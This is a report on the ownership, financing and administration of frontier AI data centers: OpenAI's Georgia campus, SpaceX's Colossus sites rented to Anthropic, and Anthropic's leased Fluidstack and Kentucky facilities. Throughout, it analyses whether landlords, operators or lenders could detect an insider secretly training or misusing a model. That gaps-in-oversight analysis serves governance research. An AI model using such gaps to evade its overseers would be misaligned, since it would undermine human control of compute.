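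The clearest difference from Abilene is that OpenAI is contracting for electricity directly with the utility, rather than through a developer. Georgia Power will supply 3.2 gigawatts, delivered in phases between 2028 and 2032. State regulators approved the contract in August, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Georgia Power, OpenAI contract approved for Effingham center*. OpenAI has also offered to cut its consumption by up to 1 gigawatt when demand on the grid is high.

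Other layers are unsettled. In the July announcement, OpenAI wrote that "significant work remains" on the project's design, financing and operating model, and mentioned "infrastructure and financing partners". A developer can sell a finished building to investors and rent it back, and can hire another firm to run the machines. OpenAI expects to become the county's largest taxpayer, which suggests that it plans to own much of the property, though leases often pass property tax on to the tenant. So OpenAI's role as designer and developer does not settle whether it will own Camellia or who will operate it.

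The price also doesn't show who will own the chips. Effingham County's leaders value the project at $20 billion. Abilene, including its computers, cost $31.2 billion for 824 megawatts of IT power, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. Camellia's 3.2 gigawatts of total power would support 2.1 to 2.7 gigawatts of IT power, so a fully equipped campus would cost $80 billion to $100 billion at Abilene's prices. The $20 billion figure is near the low end of what the powered shells alone would cost by Cleanview's figures, so it almost certainly leaves out most of the computers. OpenAI could buy those, lease them or have a cloud company bring its own.

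Van Brimmer (2026) found in *OpenAI in Georgia* that OpenAI insisted local officials sign nondisclosure agreements while it compared sites. The officials could not discuss the project in public, and residents heard about it only when OpenAI announced it. The county had added data centers to the permitted uses for industrial land about a year before OpenAI first made contact, so the company needed no rezoning, which would have brought public hearings. Brandt Herndon, who runs the county's development authority, estimated that three quarters of the projects he handles involve nondisclosure agreements, often to keep land prices from jumping.

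The county still has some control over the project through the building layer. In early November a commissioner, Roger Burdette, objected to the noise protections in the site plan, and the commission postponed its vote until November 17, according to Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Tables OpenAI Project Camellia Data Center Plan*. Three residents have also sued, alleging that planning went ahead without enough public scrutiny. IBTimes UK's *Residents Say OpenAI's $20B Data Centre Was Planned in Secret Meetings* (2026), published on November 10, still described the data center as "proposed".

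### The November 2026 commitments

On November 5, 2026, OpenAI used *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* to introduce a National Community Compact, a set of promises to the places where it builds. Two days earlier, voters had sided against data center development in all but one of 41 local ballot measures, and OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, cited the results as a reason to act, according to *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’* (Sataua, 2026).

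OpenAI promised to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers need, and to provide financial guarantees so that other customers do not bear the cost if it delays or cancels a project. It will draw less power when the grid is under strain. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* that the company will publish its building plans and noise projections before construction, and that each campus will have its own local compact with annual updates. OpenAI also said it would no longer require officials to sign nondisclosure agreements as a condition of talks, which reverses its practice in Effingham County. The exceptions are security matters, trade secrets and other sensitive information.

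According to Sataua, the promise to give residents a say covers future sites that OpenAI "owns and operates". That would exclude Abilene, and probably Pike County, which SB Energy will own and operate. OpenAI had already made some similar promises separately for Pike County, including a yearly public report on water and energy use. A lab that leases most of its capacity gives up little by making generous promises about the campuses it owns. The compact's value therefore depends on how many such campuses OpenAI builds.

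The regular electricity figures in the reports promised under OpenAI's compact would show outsiders roughly how heavily it was using a campus, though not for what, and a large, unexplained rise might prompt questions. OpenAI could very likely withhold anything more specific about the workloads under the exception for trade secrets. The compact also does not provide for an outside check on who inside OpenAI uses the machines. OpenAI wrote it for neighbors worried about noise, water and electricity bills, and it should not count as a replacement for an outside cluster operator.

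OpenAI has no campus of this kind in operation yet. Abilene is the only Stargate site that Epoch AI records as running, and other companies own its land, buildings and chips. The first building at SB Energy's Milam County campus was due in October 2026, but that campus will not qualify because SoftBank will own the hardware. Camellia is the nearest candidate, but its first power is not due until 2028. It will qualify only if OpenAI keeps both ownership and operation, and OpenAI had settled neither when it announced the project.

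## xAI's Colossus, from private cluster to rented capacity

Colossus comes closer to full control by a lab than any other site that OpenAI, xAI or Anthropic uses. The name covers two data centers in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which xAI built for its Grok models. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for the stock listing of xAI's parent company, uses the words "own and operate" for both. But in May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a direct rival.

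### The first Memphis data center

xAI built Colossus 1 inside a former Electrolux factory. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, an entry based partly on satellite images, dates the start of construction to April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared on the site. That was eleven weeks before The Information reported that xAI's talks with Oracle had ended. So xAI was already at work in Memphis before the talks collapsed, although the images can't settle whether it expected to fill the building with its own chips or with Oracle's.

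Epoch AI estimates that about 100,000 H100s were in place by September 2, 131 days after the road appeared. This is close to the 122 days SpaceX advertises. SpaceX compares its time with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center, but that benchmark is for building on undeveloped land, and xAI started with a factory shell.

By February 2025 xAI had doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips, and in July it added about 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates that capacity fell by about a quarter for several weeks that autumn while xAI replaced air-cooled chillers with cooling towers. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the site had 340 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to about 276,000 H100s, with a capital cost of $12.9 billion.

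SpaceXAI, as xAI's business is now called, owns the chips, and SpaceX runs the machines. It is less clear who owns the old factory that houses them, because the phrase "own and operate" refers to "data center clusters", which may or may not include the building.

The site draws electricity from the grid and from gas turbines. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) attributed about 240 megawatts of the turbines there to Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which rents out power equipment. So at least in September 2025, another company owned an important part of the site's power supply.

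### Colossus 2 and Southaven

xAI began Colossus 2 on March 7, 2025, by buying a warehouse of a million square feet in Memphis and two adjacent plots totaling 100 acres. In the middle of that year it bought a former Duke Energy power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Turbines at the plant supply the data center through power lines and a bank of Tesla batteries. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that xAI may have put the turbines in Mississippi to get approval faster.

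xAI bought the plant, but most of the generators were to belong to a joint venture owned 50.1 percent by Solaris and 49.9 percent by xAI, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Solaris would therefore have a majority stake in equipment the data center depends on.

In December 2025 xAI bought a third building, in Southaven, next to Colossus 2. Musk wrote that it would bring xAI's computing capacity to almost 2 gigawatts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025).

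Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 reached 946 megawatts of IT power and about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in June 2026, at a capital cost of $35.8 billion. That already exceeds what it expects from the finished Abilene campus. It projects that Colossus 2 will reach 1,531 megawatts and 1.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2027. Adding Colossus 1 would bring the total to 1,871 megawatts, in line with Musk's figure.

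The fastest construction time SpaceX claims is 91 days, for bringing the first cluster at Colossus 2 online. According to Epoch AI, however, that cluster began running in October 2025, more than seven months after xAI bought the warehouse, so the 91 days can only cover part of the work. The project was still quick. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted enough chillers for about 200 megawatts after less than six months, and calculated that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to build as much.

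| Layer | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 and Southaven |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Former Electrolux factory; title holder not named | SpaceX, through xAI's purchases |
| Electricity | Grid, plus turbines owned by Solaris (September 2025) | Power plant site bought by xAI; most turbines assigned to a joint venture with a Solaris majority (September 2025) |
| Chips | SpaceX | SpaceX |
| Cluster operation | SpaceX | SpaceX |
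| Workload | Anthropic | SpaceX, Anthropic and Cursor |
| Capacity (mid-2026) | 340 MW of IT power; 276,000 H100-equivalents | 946 MW of IT power; 1,112,000 H100-equivalents |

SpaceX may not hold legal title to all of its AI hardware. Its accounts include "failed sale-leaseback transactions", in which a company sells equipment to a financier and rents it back on terms that keep the equipment on the company's own books. SpaceX also still buys its chips from Nvidia. It plans to make its own with Tesla and Intel in a project called Terafab, but as of June 2026 SpaceX and Tesla had agreed only on a general framework.

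### The merger and the stock listing

SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. Musk already controlled both companies, so the merger gave the data centers a larger, richer owner but left him in charge of them. In 2025, the business that became SpaceX's AI segment had an operating loss of $6.4 billion and spent $12.7 billion on capital projects, while SpaceX's satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion.

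SpaceX's share sale raised much more, about $85.7 billion, and closed on June 15, 2026, according to *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The company had told investors that it would use part of the money to expand its AI computing.

The new shareholders have little say over how SpaceX uses that capacity. Most public investors hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Musk owns nearly all of the Class B shares, which carry ten. SpaceX calculated that he would have about 82.3 percent of the votes if the banks bought all the extra shares offered to them, which they did. He can elect a majority of the board with his Class B shares alone, and the remaining directors with his majority of the total vote.

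SpaceX is therefore a "controlled company" under the exchange's rules and does not need a majority of independent directors on its board. It does need an audit committee of only independent directors, but such committees usually oversee accounts and financial controls. Musk is also chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. If he were the insider misusing Grok, the directors with formal authority over him would owe him their seats.

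The listing made more information about Colossus public. Outsiders had previously learned about it mainly from Musk's posts, satellite images, permits and the press. In its prospectus, SpaceX disclosed chip counts and power figures for individual clusters and the main terms of Anthropic's rental, and said it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. The company must now also publish quarterly results.

But SpaceX has kept the contracts private. On May 29, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing them (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). SpaceX replied on June 1 that they were ordinary business agreements. A company generally has to file such an agreement if its business is "substantially dependent" on it. SpaceX argued that this did not apply because it could easily find other customers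 for the machines or use them for its own models, and because either party could leave on 90 days' notice.

SpaceX's dependence on one customer has since grown. A buyer it calls only "Customer B" supplied 19.5 percent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 34.5 percent, or about $5 billion, in the third. Bloomberg reported on October 29 that Customer B was Anthropic. That share seems to weaken the argument that SpaceX does not depend on the contracts, though SpaceX might still be able to replace Anthropic because computing capacity is scarce.

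As of October 31, no SpaceX filing since the June prospectus had named Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The later terms are public only because Anthropic was preparing its own stock listing. All these disclosures are for investors, so they cover revenue, contracts and capacity, and would not reveal whether someone at SpaceX had used an unreleased version of Grok for private purposes.

### Why SpaceX rented out its machines

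SpaceX and Anthropic signed their first agreements on May 3, 2026, and Anthropic announced the deal three days later. Anthropic would get all of Colossus 1, described as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, within the month. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) explains why Anthropic wanted the capacity: Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company had planned for tenfold annual growth, but revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter.

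SpaceX's reasons are more open to dispute. In a post that Willison quotes, Musk wrote that he was comfortable leasing out Colossus 1 because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. But Bloomberg reported in June that SpaceX had struggled to use Colossus 1 for its own models. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX had delays in passing data when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. Aging network equipment and a mixture of chip generations made matters worse.

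The two accounts are compatible, since trouble with Colossus 1 would be a good reason to move training elsewhere. The reported trouble also casts doubt on SpaceX's claim that it was the first to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", meaning one whose chips can work together as a single system. In the same document, SpaceX reaches about 1.0 gigawatt by adding the two Colossus sites together. If those sites could not work together well, the coherent part was smaller than a gigawatt when SpaceX made the claim.

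SpaceX soon rented part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic as well. By early June the agreements covered about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites. Colossus 1 has 220,000 to 230,000 GPUs, so about 100,000 of those covered would have been at Colossus 2. That is a little under a quarter of the roughly 440,000 GPUs there that month. SpaceX told investors that it had enough capacity left for its own models.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX handed over the machines. The payments would total nearly $45 billion if the agreements ran to full term, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The full rate is about $3,800 per GPU per month.

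On June 5, Google also agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month, or about $8,400 per GPU, from October 2026 through June 2029 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*). The price per GPU differs from Anthropic's, probably in part because Anthropic's share includes many older H100s. Reflection AI, another AI developer, agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026).

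Renting out chips quickly became a bigger business for SpaceX than rockets. Its AI division brought in $2.6 billion in the second quarter, compared with $962 million for its space business, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. SpaceX told investors that the compute contracts had driven the growth.

### The right to leave, and the larger deals

SpaceX and Musk described Anthropic's exit terms in three different ways over two weeks. In the version of the prospectus published on May 20, which Willison also quotes, either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, with no initial period mentioned. On May 28 Musk called the deal a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day notice period. Under the June 3 version, either party could give notice only after the first three months. Three months plus 90 days is roughly 180 days, so Musk was probably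 describing the shortest time the rental could last.

According to Cape Fear Advisors, Musk wrote that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's" and explained that SpaceX "might need it back" if computing capacity became very scarce. SpaceX also told investors in its prospectus that the deal's structure allowed it to reallocate the capacity to its own projects. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* concluded that Colossus would be a stopgap for Anthropic rather than the long-term base analysts had expected.

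Under the June terms, either company could have given notice from about August, but they enlarged the rental instead. On September 30, 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying Reuters, put its maximum value at $84.5 billion. The prospectus that Anthropic filed on October 26 raised the figure to $120.5 billion, over terms that extend into 2029. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, two and a half times the June rate, once it has all the capacity, which it expected in December.

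The larger agreements also delayed the earliest possible exit. Neither company can give ordinary notice until the initial periods end, in January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. With the 90-day notice period, the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May. As of early December 2026, SpaceX cannot yet give ordinary notice, and Anthropic would keep the machines for about four more months even if SpaceX did so as soon as it could.

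How much this leaves for Grok depends on how fast SpaceX is expanding. If Anthropic pays the same price per chip as Google for the added capacity, the extra $1.85 billion a month would cover about 220,000 GPUs. Together with Google's 110,000 and the 100,000 that Anthropic probably already had at Colossus 2, that would nearly equal the number installed at Colossus 2 in June. SpaceX therefore needs new machines to meet these contracts and still train Grok at scale. Musk planned to have more than a million GPUs running by the end of 2026, according to 凤凰网. Epoch AI's projection for Colossus 2 implies only about 720,000 there in early 2027.

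Anthropic may well be the one to end the SpaceX rental. It says it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated sites open. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, expects Anthropic to drop the SpaceX rental first, because it costs more per month on average than any other commitment Anthropic has named and is the only one that either party can end on 90 days' notice. But SpaceX could also give notice before the replacements are ready, and Anthropic would then have to find a large amount of capacity quickly.

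### Grounds for cutting Anthropic off

SpaceX has not publicly named any specific misuse that would make it end Anthropic's service. Musk claimed the right to take the machines back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, but that condition may not be in the contract. He did not say who would decide whether such harm had occurred. Willison assumed that Musk would, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

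Even if the contract includes such a condition, it would do little against a misbehaving insider. Musk wrote about the AI's actions, but an insider's misuse might consist of a few people secretly directing an obedient model. SpaceX might not connect the harm to its own machines until long after the work was finished.

SpaceX's ordinary right to end the agreements is broader, because it does not require proof of wrongdoing. SpaceX could give notice because it suspected wrongdoing or wanted the chips for Grok. But it would have to wait out the notice period, and disconnecting machines sooner could breach the contract unless a clause allows it. Many cloud contracts let the provider suspend a customer for prohibited uses, but without the text of these agreements, outsiders cannot tell whether SpaceX has such a right or what would trigger it.

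The only vetting Musk has described came before the rental began. He wrote that he had spent time with senior members of Anthropic's team to learn how they made sure Claude was "good for humanity", and that they had impressed him. He added that SpaceX would supply AI companies "taking the right steps" toward that goal. Such meetings can help someone judge a lab's leaders and their intentions, but they give little protection against an employee who later acts in secret or leaders who change their minds.

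### One operator for Grok and Claude

When SpaceX trains Grok at Colossus 2, it owns the chips, administers the cluster and chooses the workload. An engineer who secretly trained a version of Grok there might have to hide the work from the people who run the machines, but those people would also work for SpaceX. If Musk ordered the training, they would have to defy their own chief executive to stop it.

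An Anthropic insider using Colossus would depend on machines that SpaceX controls. Anthropic chooses the workload and keeps the rights to its models and data, but renting capacity gives it no evident way to inspect what SpaceX does with Grok.

SpaceX is also Anthropic's competitor. If it cut Anthropic off and cited misuse, outsiders would have trouble telling a genuine safety concern from a commercial decision, especially since SpaceX has never published a standard for judging such a claim.

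A data center's owner can also acquire an outside operator. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply computing capacity to Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, and obtained an option to buy the company for $60 billion. Epoch AI's August entry for Colossus 2 still lists Cursor as a separate user. SpaceX has since bought Anysphere, so it is now both the owner and the operator for Cursor's work.

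## Anthropic's leased and dedicated facilities

At Colossus, Anthropic uses machines that a rival owns and runs. Other companies are also building data centers to Anthropic's requirements, but Anthropic owns almost nothing in those either. Anthropic (2025) announced the first of these projects on November 12, 2025, as a "$50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure". The neocloud Fluidstack would build sites in Texas and New York, with more to follow, and the first sites would open in 2026.

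Most of the money came from lenders, so the word "investment" is misleading. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, about $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for five data centers. Companies set up for the purpose borrowed the money. Anthropic contributed a promise to pay rent for years, which lenders accepted even though its annualized revenue was under $9 billion when it announced the plan.

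### The five Fluidstack sites

Epoch AI identified these five projects in August 2026:

| Site | Developer | Planned IT power | Construction debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |
| Lake Mariner, New York | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion |
| Barber Lake, Texas | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion |
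| Abernathy | Joint venture with Fluidstack | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |

Some of these developers, including Cipher, started out in Bitcoin mining and already had sites with large power connections. Working with several developers also let Fluidstack and Anthropic build in parallel instead of waiting for one company to find every site.

Lake Mariner was partly running by early November. According to *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026), TeraWulf's executives told investors that the CB3 building was online and that Fluidstack's lease there had begun on July 13. In CB4, two of the four halls had equipment installed and switched on but were not yet earning rent. The other two halls were due before the end of the year, and a third building, CB5, by the end of March 2027.

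That is a small part of the plan. CB4 and CB5 will have 168 megawatts each, which leaves 42 of Lake Mariner's 378 megawatts for CB3. This is about 3 percent of the 1,428 megawatts planned across the five sites. Adding the two active halls in CB4 would raise the share to about 9 percent if all four of its halls are the same size. TeraWulf reported that 102 megawatts at Lake Mariner were earning rent in the third quarter, but if CB3 accounts for 42 of those, the other 60 or so probably serve other tenants.

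Barber Lake was further behind. Cipher's first rent from AI computing came from another site, Black Pearl, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). Cipher expected halls at both sites to open through the end of December. It had extended the Barber Lake lease to 20 years. For the other three sites, Epoch AI gives capacity and debt but no opening dates.

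### Lake Mariner, layer by layer

Lake Mariner is the best example of how Anthropic can direct a site while owning none of it.

| Layer | Who holds it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Land | TeraWulf's campus; title holder not named | Part of the package that TeraWulf brought to the project |
| Powered shell | Project companies sponsored by TeraWulf | Fluidstack rents each building for ten years, with two five-year options to extend |
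| Electricity | TeraWulf supplied the power connection; utility's customer not named | Not disclosed |
| Accelerators | AI XPV Platform, a financing company | Anthropic leases racks of Google's TPUs for five years |
| Cluster operation | Fluidstack provides operating services; holder of administrative access not disclosed | Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the services |
| Workload | Anthropic | Anthropic chooses what runs |

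Anthropic pays Fluidstack for data center space and for installing and operating equipment. Fluidstack uses its own money or Anthropic's to pay rent to TeraWulf's project companies, which repay the lenders who financed the buildings. Anthropic separately pays rent for the TPUs to AI XPV Platform, which borrowed money to buy them and uses the rent to repay that debt. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying, and Broadcom has made a similar promise for most of the chip debt.

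AI XPV Platform is a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists to hold the assets and debts of one transaction. Its racks will go into all five Fluidstack sites. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt grows roughly in step with the equipment that secures it.

This arrangement separates owning the chips from administering them. Oracle at Abilene and SpaceX at Colossus do both, so they have a legal claim to the machines and technical access to them. AI XPV Platform has the legal claim, but a financing vehicle like this ordinarily has no engineers of its own and no reason to monitor what its tenant computes, so it is unlikely to notice an insider's misuse.

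The different lease lengths also favor Anthropic. The chip leases will expire about halfway through the first term of the building leases. If Anthropic and Fluidstack keep their agreement, Anthropic could then lease newer chips from another company and put them in the same halls. The chips are the most expensive part of the site. TeraWulf estimates its building costs at about $8.9 million per megawatt of IT power, while the TPU debt comes to as much as $34.5 million per megawatt, nearly four times that amount.

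### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic now makes wider use of this approach, leasing chips in buildings that others run, under the name Anthropic Direct. Its October prospectus, as quoted by Global Data Center Hub, describes a strategy "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". The November amendment kept this description, and Cape Fear Advisors quotes Anthropic as deferring the chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain".

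Anthropic commits to a building first, because power and construction take years. It generally arranges the computing 12 to 18 months ahead. If demand is lower than expected, it may owe rent on an empty hall, but it won't also have signed for chips, which cost several times as much and lose value quickly. If demand is higher, it already has space for the chips. Anthropic acknowledges that it has underestimated its needs in the past.

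Waiting also lets Anthropic choose among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips when the building is ready. Its ability to run Claude on all four gives it more options than most tenants have. But different chips need different power and cooling, so Global Data Center Hub's argument that a building leased today can take whichever chips arrive is probably too simple.

Anthropic says its first Anthropic Direct facility opened in 2026 but does not name it. It lists a Fluidstack company among its suppliers, for developing and running data centers, and Lake Mariner's CB3 fits the description and the date. Forlini reports that Anthropic began signing contracts for the program around September 30, but CB3's lease began in July, and Epoch AI found in August that the TPU racks had started to arrive. If CB3 was the first facility, the September date must refer to a later group of contracts.

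The longest commitments last 20 years and cover power and some data centers. Their payments rise annually, and their "take-or-pay" terms require Anthropic to pay for computing capacity whether or not it uses it. Some sites will have their own natural gas power plants, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel, with no cap on the cost. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of another company's contract to buy electricity for a US data center. Anthropic therefore carries much of the financial risk even where a developer owns the power plant.

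Anthropic may soon own some of the equipment too. In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had paid $3.4 billion to take over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of Caterpillar generators from OnePWR, a San Antonio company (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*). That is about seven times what Anthropic spent on all property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Anthropic could keep the generators or pass them on to its data center developers.

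Better Data Center Project, which studies how data centers get their electricity, estimates in *How AI is powered* (2026) that Anthropic's emissions will be up to 32 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2028. The estimate includes emissions from both on-site power plants and the grid.

Anthropic expects capital spending, leases and similar commitments to make up a growing share of its infrastructure costs. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. The offering would give Anthropic more money to buy equipment outright, but far too little to replace the leases.

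### Kentucky and Theseus Infrastructure

At some newer sites, Anthropic rents the building directly rather than through Fluidstack. TeraWulf is developing a campus called Justified in Hawesville, Kentucky, which it will lease to Anthropic for 20 years. Cape Fear Advisors found that the lease covers roughly 401 megawatts and is worth about $19 billion to TeraWulf. By November, foundation work had begun on the three buildings, which TeraWulf planned to deliver in phases from late 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

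This lease fits a plan that The Information reported on June 11. According to The US News' *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*, Anthropic wanted to lease and operate its own data centers and had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements for over a gigawatt in the United States. Preliminary agreements can fall through, so they are weaker evidence than a signed lease with a delivery schedule.

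Theseus Infrastructure, the platform that Macquarie's funds will own with Singapore's GIC, would also lease buildings directly to Anthropic. The three partners announced the platform on August 10, 2026, and plan to look for sites together, starting in the United States.

Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, concluded that Anthropic would neither own nor fund the sites, only pay rent. However, Macquarie's announcement says that its funds and GIC will supply "the majority of the equity for each project" without saying who will supply the rest, so Anthropic could still contribute some. Anthropic will be the "anchor tenant", or main tenant, so the sites may also have others. Theseus was announced as a plan for obtaining data centers, and Dina noted that the partners gave no locations, capacity, budget or schedule.

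The Fluidstack sites have several developers, each with its own project companies and lenders, so no single landlord knows about more than its own part of the plan. Theseus, by contrast, could become the landlord of many Anthropic campuses and see how quickly the company was adding capacity across all of them. Whether it could also see any of the computing depends on whether it runs the machines.

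Ten days after the Theseus announcement, a separate 2,900-acre project in Texas became public, with Anthropic as its main tenant. Dina (2026) reported in *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* that the investment firm Eagle Point was lending about $1.3 billion of a $16 billion financing package. Here too, outside investors were financing a site built around Anthropic's needs.

### The cloud contracts

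The dedicated sites supplement Anthropic's cloud computing. Anthropic has promised minimum payments to its three main cloud providers. Google's is the largest, at $121.3 billion, followed by Amazon's at $110 billion and Microsoft's at $44.9 billion, according to the November 2 amendment to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The Google minimum had risen by $6.8 billion since the October filing. Spread evenly over the contracts' terms, the three minimums total about $34 billion a year, slightly less than Anthropic would pay SpaceX for a year at the full rate.

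The Google and Microsoft contracts run to mid-2033 and the Amazon contract to April 2036. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach. The Microsoft contract is slightly more flexible, because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

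These terms make it expensive for Anthropic to move its work away from cloud providers. It could shift training to sites such as Lake Mariner, but it would then have to find other uses for the cloud capacity or pay for idle machines. When it announced its Amazon agreement, Anthropic still called Amazon's cloud its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads". So an outside company is likely to keep administering much of the hardware that trains Claude, even if the dedicated sites open on time.

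The dedicated sites are still small compared with Anthropic's total planned capacity. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter drawing on The Information's reporting, puts that total at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. The five Fluidstack sites would supply less than a tenth of the 2028 figure if both counts measure power the same way. Kentucky would add less than 3 percent.

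### What the dollar totals count

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $125.2 billion to $895.4 billion. They differ because they cover different contracts and dates.

| Amount | What it counts | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125.2 billion | Rent for Anthropic Direct over five-year leases, excluding interest | October filing | Forlini |
| $265.6 billion | Fixed or minimum purchases, over 1 to 20 years | June 30 | Global Data Center Hub |
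| $321.4 billion | Leases signed but not yet started | June 30 | Global Data Center Hub |
| About $245 billion | Minimum obligations from agreements signed or changed later | After June 30 | Global Data Center Hub |
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | November amendment | Sean |
| $895.4 billion | All compute and infrastructure commitments | November amendment | Sean |
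| $213.8 billion | The part of the $895.4 billion that is conditional or that a party can end | November amendment | Cape Fear Advisors |
| $125 billion to $150 billion | Estimated further TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, outside the main commitments table | November amendment | Sean |

Several of these amounts overlap. The cloud minimums and the conditional commitments are both part of the $895.4 billion, and Global Data Center Hub warns against adding up the measures in the October filing. The $321.4 billion lease figure doesn't measure how much data center space Anthropic rents, because under American accounting rules a contract can count as a lease if it gives a customer control of particular equipment, even when a cloud company owns the building.

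The $125.2 billion for Anthropic Direct is probably mostly rent for chips, because it covers five years. That is the usual term of Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom, whereas its building leases can run for 20. The sum may overlap with the $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases. Broadcom is lending Anthropic some of the rent through notes worth up to $42 billion at 9 percent interest, which Anthropic does not have to pay in cash at first, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

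Forlini's total of up to $567 billion adds the later TPU estimate to $417 billion of other commitments. Forlini dates the $417 billion to December 31, 2025, but Global Data Center Hub found that on that date Anthropic had only about $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started, so Anthropic must have signed most of the $417 billion in 2026.

Even the November total includes capacity that Anthropic may not receive. Almost a quarter of the total either depends on conditions, such as a supplier raising money or obtaining permits, or can be terminated. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the neocloud Lambda will lapse if Lambda cannot secure a lease on its facility. Anthropic warned investors that some suppliers rely on outside financing and that capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive.

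### Who has administrative access

Anthropic's cloud providers administer the machines it rents from them, as SpaceX does at Colossus. No public account identifies which company has administrative access at the dedicated sites. In describing the facilities, Anthropic did not specify whether contractors only maintain the equipment or also control the software.

The evidence slightly favors the view that Anthropic controls the software. Anthropic leases the TPUs itself instead of buying computing time from Fluidstack, and it already has its own system for distributing work across different clouds and chips. The Information also reported that Anthropic wanted to "operate" its data centers. But a contractor could still have full administrative rights.

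Anthropic probably has more say over access at Lake Mariner than OpenAI has at Abilene. Oracle can administer the Abilene cluster because it owns the chips. Fluidstack does not own the TPUs at Lake Mariner, so any access it has comes from a service contract with Anthropic. If Anthropic's leaders wanted to hide a workload from Fluidstack, they might be able to narrow that access or give Fluidstack's work to Anthropic staff, depending on the contract. An engineer acting alone would find that harder, since changing a contractor's access would normally involve other people at Anthropic.

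Fluidstack has no announced role in Kentucky or in Theseus. Anthropic has not publicly committed to hiring an outside cluster operator for those sites or to running the clusters itself.

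## What landlords, lenders and guarantors can see and demand

Apart from whoever runs the machines, the companies that paid for a data center that a lab directs itself have the most at stake of any outsiders. They have contracts, inspectors and the right to take property back, but these could restrain an insider only if they covered the work the computers do.

### How rent pays for a site

The financing starts when a lab, or a cloud company that serves it, agrees to lease a building for 10 to 20 years. The developer puts the project into a new company, which borrows most of the construction cost against the promised rent. Lenders usually take a mortgage on the building and a claim on the rent. A separate company may borrow to buy the chips, using them as security for the loan, and lease them to the lab, often for five years.

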